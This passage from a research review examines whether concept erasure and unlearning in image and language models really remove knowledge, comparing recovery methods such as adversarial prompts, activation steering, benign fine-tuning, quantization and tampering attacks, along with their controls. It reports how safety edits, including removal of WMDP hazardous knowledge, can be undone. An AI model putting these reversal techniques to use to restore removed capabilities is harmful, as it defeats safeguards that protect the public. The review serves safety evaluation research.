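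CCE, the last of the text-based tests, scored only 3.5% for nudity on the unedited model, which can certainly draw nudity, but 46.5% after ESD and 49.3% after AdvUnlearn. A recovery test should score high on an unedited model. When it doesn't, a low score on an edited model isn't evidence of erasure.

### The winner and its tests

VisualErase has the lowest score in nearly every column, but the team that designed it also designed the text-free test. Its training changes what the model draws with an empty prompt, which is the condition TINA+ tests. When Xiang and colleagues left out that part of the training, the text-free score for Van Gogh rose from 0% to 66%. They also report the test's results for versions that change different weights, and they chose the nudity version partly because it scored zero. They did not train on the test's outputs, but a score that helped select a model is an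 optimistic estimate of how it would do on a new test.

Measured with NudeNet, VisualErase ranks fourth on UDA for nudity, behind SalUn, AdvUnlearn and STEREO. The comparison is uneven because the percentages for the older methods are consistent with a total of 142 cases, while those for VisualErase are consistent with 118.

VisualErase reached zero with little loss of general image quality. After the Van Gogh edit, its FID on everyday captions was 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the unedited model. SalUn also scored zero on all six text-based nudity tests, but its FID rose to 31.1. An outside group could use its own test to check whether VisualErase's advantage extends beyond the seven tests its designers chose.

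### Whether the test puts the concept back

All of these recovery tests supply some information about the target. The optimized input comes from a search guided by the target, the partly generated image may already contain a faint church, and the text-free test begins with a finished picture. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) reported earlier, in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, that the right starting noise can make an erased model produce high-quality images of the erased concept, and they took this to mean that the information persists. But a flexible enough search might also succeed on a model that never had the information.

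Xiang and colleagues ran the original version of their text-free test on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. The test "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 60% of cases and Taylor Swift in 88%. They then added a constraint that keeps the process close to how a diffusion model normally works, and both rates fell to 0%. The tables above use the revised version.

The random network is a valuable control, but it rules out only the crudest failure. It can't draw any face. A generator that had learned from millions of faces, none of them Taylor Swift's, might still reproduce hers from a photograph because it knows how faces work. The control that answers the objection is a retrained reference, which has learned everything except the concept. If $r$ is the recovery rate, the share of the original ability that remains could then be estimated as

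$$\frac{r_{\text{edited}} - r_{\text{never}}}{r_{\text{unedited}} - r_{\text{never}}}.$$

For Taylor Swift after STEREO, the edited model scores 94% and the unedited model 100%. If a model never trained on images of her scored 10%, the edited model would have kept about 93% of the ability. If that baseline were 80%, the estimate would be 70%, and at 94% it would be zero. None of these studies measured the baseline. Without retraining, evaluators could approximate it by running the test on photographs of private individuals who do not appear in the training data. If the model reproduced their faces as often as Swift's, the 94% would not be evidence that it had retained knowledge of her.

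The same control would show whether zero is the right score to aim for. VisualErase trains the model to turn pictures of the target concept into something else, and there is no reason to expect this behavior from a model that lacks the concept. Its 0% could therefore be lower than the score of a model trained without any Van Gogh paintings.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, used a different kind of control. They took a signal from the original model's activations that distinguishes, for example, a cat from a dog in the same scene, and added it to the edited model's activations without changing the prompt or the weights. They compared its effect with that of signals of matched strength based on random features or on another concept. The table gives the average share of images in which a detector found the target, over 67 combinations of concept and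 editing method.

| Signal | All | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random features | 2% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Another concept | 4% | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| The target | 40% | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% |

The controls rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would bring the target back, but not that the signal itself supplied the concept. Shi and colleagues found that the signal could produce the target even when the prompt didn't mention it, and they say it is still unresolved how much information remains after erasure.

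The low rates for styles do not prove that the styles were gone, because a cruder signal that used all of the activations instead of a few selected features recovered styles 37% of the time. Some detections also came from images that did not show the actual object, such as cat fur without a cat. Shi and colleagues treat the whole table as exploratory because they had looked at the test images while making design choices. In the exploratory results, the signal restored cats in 76% of images after UCE had erased them. In a new test with a fixed design, it restored them in only 7 of 48 images, compared with none for the random signal.

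### After fine-tuning on pictures of a dog

Fine-tuning on unrelated images avoids the problem because it supplies nothing about the target. Many people also fine-tune published weights this way to teach a generator their own pet or product. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li and colleagues used seven methods to erase the concept of guns, then fine-tuned each model on four pictures of a dog, using three common customization techniques. The table shows how often ordinary gun prompts then produced a gun. ResAlign is an earlier method designed to survive fine-tuning, and SHACE is Li and colleagues' own.

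| Method | Before | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| FMN | 26% | 30% | 32% | 28% |
| SPM | 22% | 24% | 26% | 30% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

These percentages appear to be based on 50 images per model, so one image accounts for two percentage points and most of the changes could be chance. The exceptions after DreamBooth are ESD, which goes from 1 image of a gun to 12 (p ≈ 0.002), and Co-Erasing, which goes from none to 7 (p ≈ 0.01). Four pictures of a dog would not teach a model to draw guns, so these two increases are better evidence that the ability survived the edit than much larger numbers from tests that supply the target. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) also reports that erased concepts often return after light fine-tuning.

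Across the seven methods, the standard-prompt score only moderately predicts the score after DreamBooth (rank correlation 0.62). The prediction failed badly for a version of SHACE without its usual restriction, which is to avoid changing the parts of the network that fine-tuning tends to leave alone. Before DreamBooth, this version drew no guns on ordinary prompts and had the lowest UDA score of the seven versions compared, 4%. Afterward, it scored 34% on ordinary prompts and 44% on UDA, the highest of all, so an evaluator choosing by UDA would have picked the least durable version.

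The prompt searches also give conflicting results on the effect of fine-tuning. For ESD's model, DreamBooth raised the UDA score from 20% to 51% but lowered the P4D score from 47% to 24%. Both tests are supposed to measure the same vulnerability, and the model's ability to draw guns can't have both increased and decreased. At least one of the searches probably worked better on one version of the model than on the other, which is another reason to treat each score as a lower bound.

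As with VisualErase, SHACE does best in its designers' own tests. They chose which parts to protect by studying the same three techniques, although SHACE also resisted two others, with 4% of prompts producing a gun after each. Li and colleagues limit their claim to fine-tuning on unrelated material. They say that no existing edit of the weights, including SHACE, is generally guaranteed to withstand fine-tuning on pictures of the target itself.

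## Language models: forgetting scores set against relearning and compression

Further training or the routine step of storing the weights at lower precision can also bring back forgotten text in language models. The best-known results date from 2024 and concern the editing methods used then. Newer studies confirm some of these results, dispute the explanation of others, and describe a few methods that make forgotten text harder to recover.

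### Rounding the weights

Dorna and colleagues used compression to 4 bits per weight to test metrics. This is the cleanest recovery test for text because compression adds no information about the target. It is also realistic, since many people compress models to run them on cheaper hardware.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compressed models that six unlearning methods had edited for the MUSE benchmark. Each cell shows the text-overlap score (out of 100) before and after 4-bit compression.

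| Model | News, verbatim | News, knowledge | Books, verbatim | Books, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent | stays at 0 | stays at 0 | stays at 0 | stays at 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 |
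| KL minimization | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 25.4 | 0.0 → 7.0 | 0.0 → 5.3 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 |

In the first two rows, which are the controls, compression lowered the original model's scores and changed the reference model's only a little. On news knowledge, the four methods that protect the retain set scored between 50.1 and 53.7 after compression, close to the compressed original (54.4) and far above the compressed reference (36.0). Zhang and colleagues report that, on average, compression raised the share of targeted knowledge kept by these four methods' models from 21% to 83%. Gradient ascent stayed at zero only because it had ruined the model.

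Compression rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, which can erase small edits. In the paper's example, the largest weight in a block is 200, so the step is 200/8 = 25 at 4 bits and 200/128 ≈ 1.6 at 8 bits. If an edit moves a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 at 4 bits, and the edit disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so the edit survives. Researchers usually keep unlearning edits small to protect the model's other abilities, so coarse rounding removes much of the edit. Compression to 8 bits left most of the scores nearly unchanged.

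Larger edits should therefore last longer, but they can do more damage. Zhang and colleagues tried larger edits to only the parts of the network most involved in the forget set. On the Harry Potter books, verbatim overlap stayed at 0.0 after compression, both with gradient difference and with NPO plus retain training. However, the score on a general test of facts fell from the original model's 9.1 to 0.0 with gradient difference, and to 7.3 with NPO plus retain training.

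Compression to 4 bits remains a problem for some of the newest methods. On TOFU, *TULIP* (2026) had the best forget quality of the methods it compared after 8-bit compression, but its robustness declined at 4 bits. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also found more leftover memorization at 4 bits than at 8. The method in *RepSelect* (2026) did better on WMDP's biosecurity questions, where neither compression nor fine-tuning on harmless documents raised its model's probability of the right answer by more than 0.1 points. The paper's main fine-tuning test, which used different documents, was at least as strong as either of these for every method.

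### Fine-tuning on related text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues edited Zephyr-7B to forget WMDP's hazardous material, then fine-tuned it on a small amount of general public information about related subjects, which did not contain the answers. GPT-4 graded the model's open-ended answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The original model scored 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 1.67, and fine-tuning raised it to 5.20. Fine-tuning also raised the score from 1.09 to 5.20 after gradient difference and from 1.00 to 5.08 after NPO. Doshi and Stickland (2024) likewise found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after LLMU and RMU.

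The WMDP scores are hard to interpret because the edited model's answers could be garbled text, which GPT-4 would grade near 1 whatever the model knew. Any training on normal prose might restore fluent writing, and a fluent model with some general knowledge of biology would score above 1. The experiment lacks a control model that never trained on the hazardous papers but was fine-tuned on the same public information.

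Hu and colleagues ran tests with names and titles that are harder to explain away. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5 forget ten TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it on material that omitted certain book titles. When asked for another book by Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, the model gave the made-up title "Tensor Law" before fine-tuning and the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan", afterwards. More than 70% of the omitted titles came back when the unlearning had been light, but fewer did when it had been heavier.

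Hu and colleagues tested what helps a model recover forgotten text. They taught a model lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, then made it forget the pair. Fine-tuning on English text that ended in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test, although that text didn't contain "Mark". Fine-tuning on lists of female names restored it 20% of the time, and on gibberish 9%. The pair never returned if it had appeared only once in each original list. They concluded that recovery is stronger when the fine-tuning text is related to what the model forgot.

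Yoon, Hong and colleagues (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, 2026) doubt that topic is the main reason fine-tuning restores forgotten material. BLUR, the benchmark with overlapping forget and retain sets, had reported more recovery from text on closer topics, but its fine-tuning sets differed in size, so the models also received different amounts of training. When Yoon and colleagues equalized the training and compared the best score from each run, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much forgotten material as passages about Harry Potter. Comparing best scores treats all the sets alike, though it may hide some differences between them.

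Yoon and colleagues made a model forget ten TOFU authors and then asked for their full names. Fine-tuning on full-name questions about *other* authors brought back more of the forgotten names than fine-tuning on different questions about the *same* authors, so the form of the questions mattered more than which authors they were about. Unlearning had mostly lowered the probability of the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" and had affected the names less. Once fine-tuning restored the phrase, the model produced the name too. A question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa cannot teach a model the full name of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so the model must have retained that name after unlearning.

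A remedy that follows from this diagnosis is to reword the forget questions in many ways before editing with gradient ascent. With this change, no forgotten name came back after 50 steps of editing. The model also did less badly on the authors it was supposed to keep, with an overlap score of 0.41 instead of 0.10.

### When the test supplies the answer

A rise in accuracy after fine-tuning is evidence of surviving knowledge only if the new data could not have taught the model to answer better. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that this condition can fail even for invented facts. They wrote multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on some of them. Its accuracy on the held-out questions improved significantly. The model had no earlier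 knowledge of these authors, so it must have picked up regularities in the questions or become better at answering multiple-choice tests.

They raise a similar objection to searches for a text prefix that makes an edited model answer correctly. A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits. Encoding the correct option for 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions takes $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits. The prefix could therefore, in principle, contain the answers that the search seems to recover from the model.

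But a prefix can have room for the answers without containing them. The search used fewer than ten questions, so there was little chance for the answers to the others to end up in the prefix. Feng and colleagues' supporting experiment doesn't establish whether a prefix found this way contains answers. They trained a copy of a small Llama model to memorize the whole WMDP biosecurity test, then used that copy and seven questions to search for a prefix. The prefix raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may have contained answers from the copy, or it may have helped the ordinary model use what it already knew. Testing a second prefix, found with a copy that had not memorized the test, would help distinguish these explanations.

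Their evidence that results depend on the task is stronger. With such a prefix, an edited Zephyr-7B got 53.9% of the biosecurity questions right when it chose a letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. By the earlier estimate for WMDP, a model that knew no biology but exploited every shortcut in the options would get about 49%, so part of the recovery may be a return of test-taking skill. After fine-tuning, accuracy also recovered much more when evaluators compared the probabilities of the four letters than when they compared those of the full answer texts, especially for NPO. Hu and colleagues also found that RMU was easy to reverse on multiple-choice questions, but they could not get the RMU model to complete sentences correctly again.

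Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and report how much information a test could add to the model, and test recovery in several answer formats, but they do not show that the earlier conclusions were wrong. They cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on five retained examples, which could hardly have taught the answers to hundreds of questions, raised an RMU model's biosecurity accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%.

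### Facts left out of the new data

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test around this problem. They make a model forget a large set of unrelated facts, fine-tune it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the rest. If knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone guess when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, a correct answer about the king must come from the weights. The result is a recovery rate:

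$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the edited model on held-out facts, after fine-tuning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the same facts, after the same fine-tuning}}.$$

They edited Llama 3 8B with RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, and chose settings that reduced its accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% for dates of historical events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates.

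This measure somewhat overstates recovery because guessing on four-option questions gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scores 80% and the edited model scores 70.4%, the recovery rate is 70.4/80 = 88%, but a model that only guessed would have a rate of 25/80 ≈ 31%. After subtracting chance accuracy from both scores, the edited model's recovery is (70.4 − 25)/(80 − 25) ≈ 83%, which is still most of the knowledge.

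As a control, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years. A model that had never learned these birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same fine-tuning, and some of the excess over the 25% expected from guessing probably comes from picking the best of many runs. The control works well for birthdays, but they had no such model for historical dates or WMDP, so the argument there depends on the facts being as unrelated as they look.

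After gradient difference and training on wrong answers, the birthdays mostly stayed forgotten, with recovery rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that never learned them would have a rate of about 32%, so by this test the two methods came close to complete removal. RMU's recovery rate was still high. The model had learned the birthdays, unlike the other facts, through fine-tuning, as models do in TOFU and MUSE. Such facts may be easier to remove than those from a model's main training, so success on those benchmarks may be weak evidence that a method can remove the facts people usually worry about. However, Deeb and Roger tried only one fine-tuned dataset.

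An earlier version of their paper had reported that the forgotten birthdays came back too. A reviewer's question about duplicate names revealed that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. Most of the apparent recovery for these two methods disappeared once the duplicates were removed.

### How fast would a model learn from nothing?

Another way to separate remembering from learning is to give the same lessons to a retrained reference. Hermann Ebbinghaus used the same idea in 1885 to study his own forgetting. He measured "savings", the share of the original learning effort that he was spared when he learned something again. For an edited model, the savings could be

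$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{edited}}}{n_{\text{reference}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples a model needs to reach a chosen accuracy.

In this invented example, both models start at chance on four-option questions.

| Examples | Edited, taught facts | Reference, taught facts | Edited, held-out facts | Reference, held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
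| 50 | 60% | 32% | 55% | 27% |
| 400 | 75% | 60% | 58% | 30% |

The edited model reaches 60% after 50 examples and the reference after 400, so the savings are 1 − 50/400 = 87.5%. The edited model's rise to 75% is weak evidence on its own, because the reference also reaches 60% after starting from nothing. On the held-out facts, the reference gains five points, from practice or from patterns in the data, while the edited model gains 33. This 28-point difference is the best evidence that knowledge survived. If the two models had learned at the same rate in every column, the recovery would not be evidence against the edit.

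Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean text and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the first model to imitate the reference's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs nearly matched. When they taught both models Korean, the first model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same reference, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. They found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

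This finding is a problem for benchmarks that compare only a model's outputs with the reference's, as TOFU's forget quality does. The imitator would look almost perfectly unlearned on such a benchmark, even though its weights still held enough Korean to speed up relearning. The definition of unlearning allows distance from the reference to be measured in either weights or behavior, and whether the imitator counts as unlearned depends on which is measured.

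Lee and colleagues developed a more durable unlearning method. They edit a model, add random noise to the weights of a copy of the edited model, and then train that copy to imitate the edited model. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. These results come from small models with artificial tasks, though the method also made forgetting more robust on WMDP.

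Relearning speed can also mislead, because some editing methods aim to slow fine-tuning, which reduces the savings without necessarily removing any knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, and recovered the held-out facts after a wider search over training settings. A fair comparison therefore uses the fastest learning that evaluators can achieve for each model, as Lee and colleagues did.

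### Do the rankings survive?

Standard scores could still help a developer choose a method if the methods that score best before recovery also score best after it. Across the six methods in Zhang and colleagues' table, the rank correlation between scores before and after compression ranges from 0.87 to 0.94, depending on the column. Much of this agreement comes from gradient ascent and plain NPO, whose models had stopped answering anything. Among the other four methods, the correlations range from 0.6 to 1.0, but four methods are too few for a firm conclusion. Their news knowledge scores after compression also differ by less than four points, so there is little difference to rank them by.

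*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions before any attempt to recover the knowledge, after the most successful of five prompt-based attempts, and after the most successful of six attempts that changed activations or weights. The last column is a score that combines forgetting with damage to other abilities, where 1 is ideal.

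| Method | Before | Best prompt test | Best internal test | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
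| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |

ELM had the lowest accuracy of the eight methods before recovery and the highest after the internal tests, where it matched the unedited model. Across the eight methods, accuracy before recovery has a rank correlation of −0.59 with accuracy after the best internal test and 0.31 with accuracy after the best prompt test. The combined score was no better at predicting resistance to the internal tests. Its correlation with resistance was −0.44, whereas a positive value would mean that methods with better scores were more resistant. With only eight methods, a correlation has to reach about ±0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so these results do not show that the order reverses. However, they give developers no reason to expect that the method with the best standard score will be the hardest to undo.

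The narrow range of the standard scores is probably part of the reason. All eight lie between 24% and 32%, near the 25% that guessing would give, and Che and colleagues had chosen the version of each model with the best unlearning score. When every method scores near chance, small differences are weak evidence of how much knowledge each model retains. TAR resisted best, but its model could hardly write fluently.

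Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers from WMDP's own collections, and there was no control model that lacked the knowledge. Still, the models probably did not learn most of the recovered knowledge from this training. A single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, or over 300 additional correct answers on a test of 1,273 questions.

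Across 65 edited models, however, Che and colleagues found that three underlying dimensions accounted for 89% of the variation in how much the eleven tests recovered, so the tests should not be counted as eleven independent confirmations.

### What recovery refutes

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after editing. The edit has removed the answer only if

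$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about the other. In other words, if Juan Carlos had become king in a different year, the edited weights should not be predictably different. Recovering the date from a model, with a test that could not have supplied it, shows that the edit failed this standard. A failed attempt at recovery doesn't show that the edit met it, because the information might be stored in a way that the attempt didn't reach.

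For published weights, recovery is therefore strong evidence against a claim of removal. It is usually strong evidence against a claim of lasting suppression too, because anyone who downloads the model can compress it or train it further. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes current methods as easy to reverse in this way. If the retrained reference, which never trained on the material, learns it just as quickly from the same texts, the edited model gives a downloader no advantage in relearning it.

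A company that lets users send only prompts to its model is making a different claim, that those users can't recover the knowledge. When Che and colleagues tested a model that had undergone representation rerouting, their best prompt test raised accuracy from 26% to only 28%, while changes inside the model raised it to 66%. The increase to 66% shows that the knowledge survived, but users who can't access the weights can't exploit that. Yoon and colleagues, in their position paper on the word "unlearning", accept such a claim, provided that nobody relies on it to withstand later changes to the model. Deeb and Roger also grant that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach.

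Che and colleagues argue that internal tests are useful even for hosted models, because nobody can try every prompt. In their experiments, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt test on 64 of 65 models, and at least as much as private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of 65. Fine-tuning thus gives a conservative, high estimate of what undiscovered prompts might achieve, though the gap between 28% and 66% suggests that the estimate can be far too high.

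How to evaluate a hosted model also depends on what the company does with it. If the company compresses the model to save money, evaluators need to test the compressed version. If it lets customers fine-tune the model, it is in a position much closer to that of a company that publishes the weights. Refusing training data about the forgotten subject may not prevent relearning, because in Yoon and colleagues' TOFU experiments, training on harmless questions about other people brought back the forgotten names.
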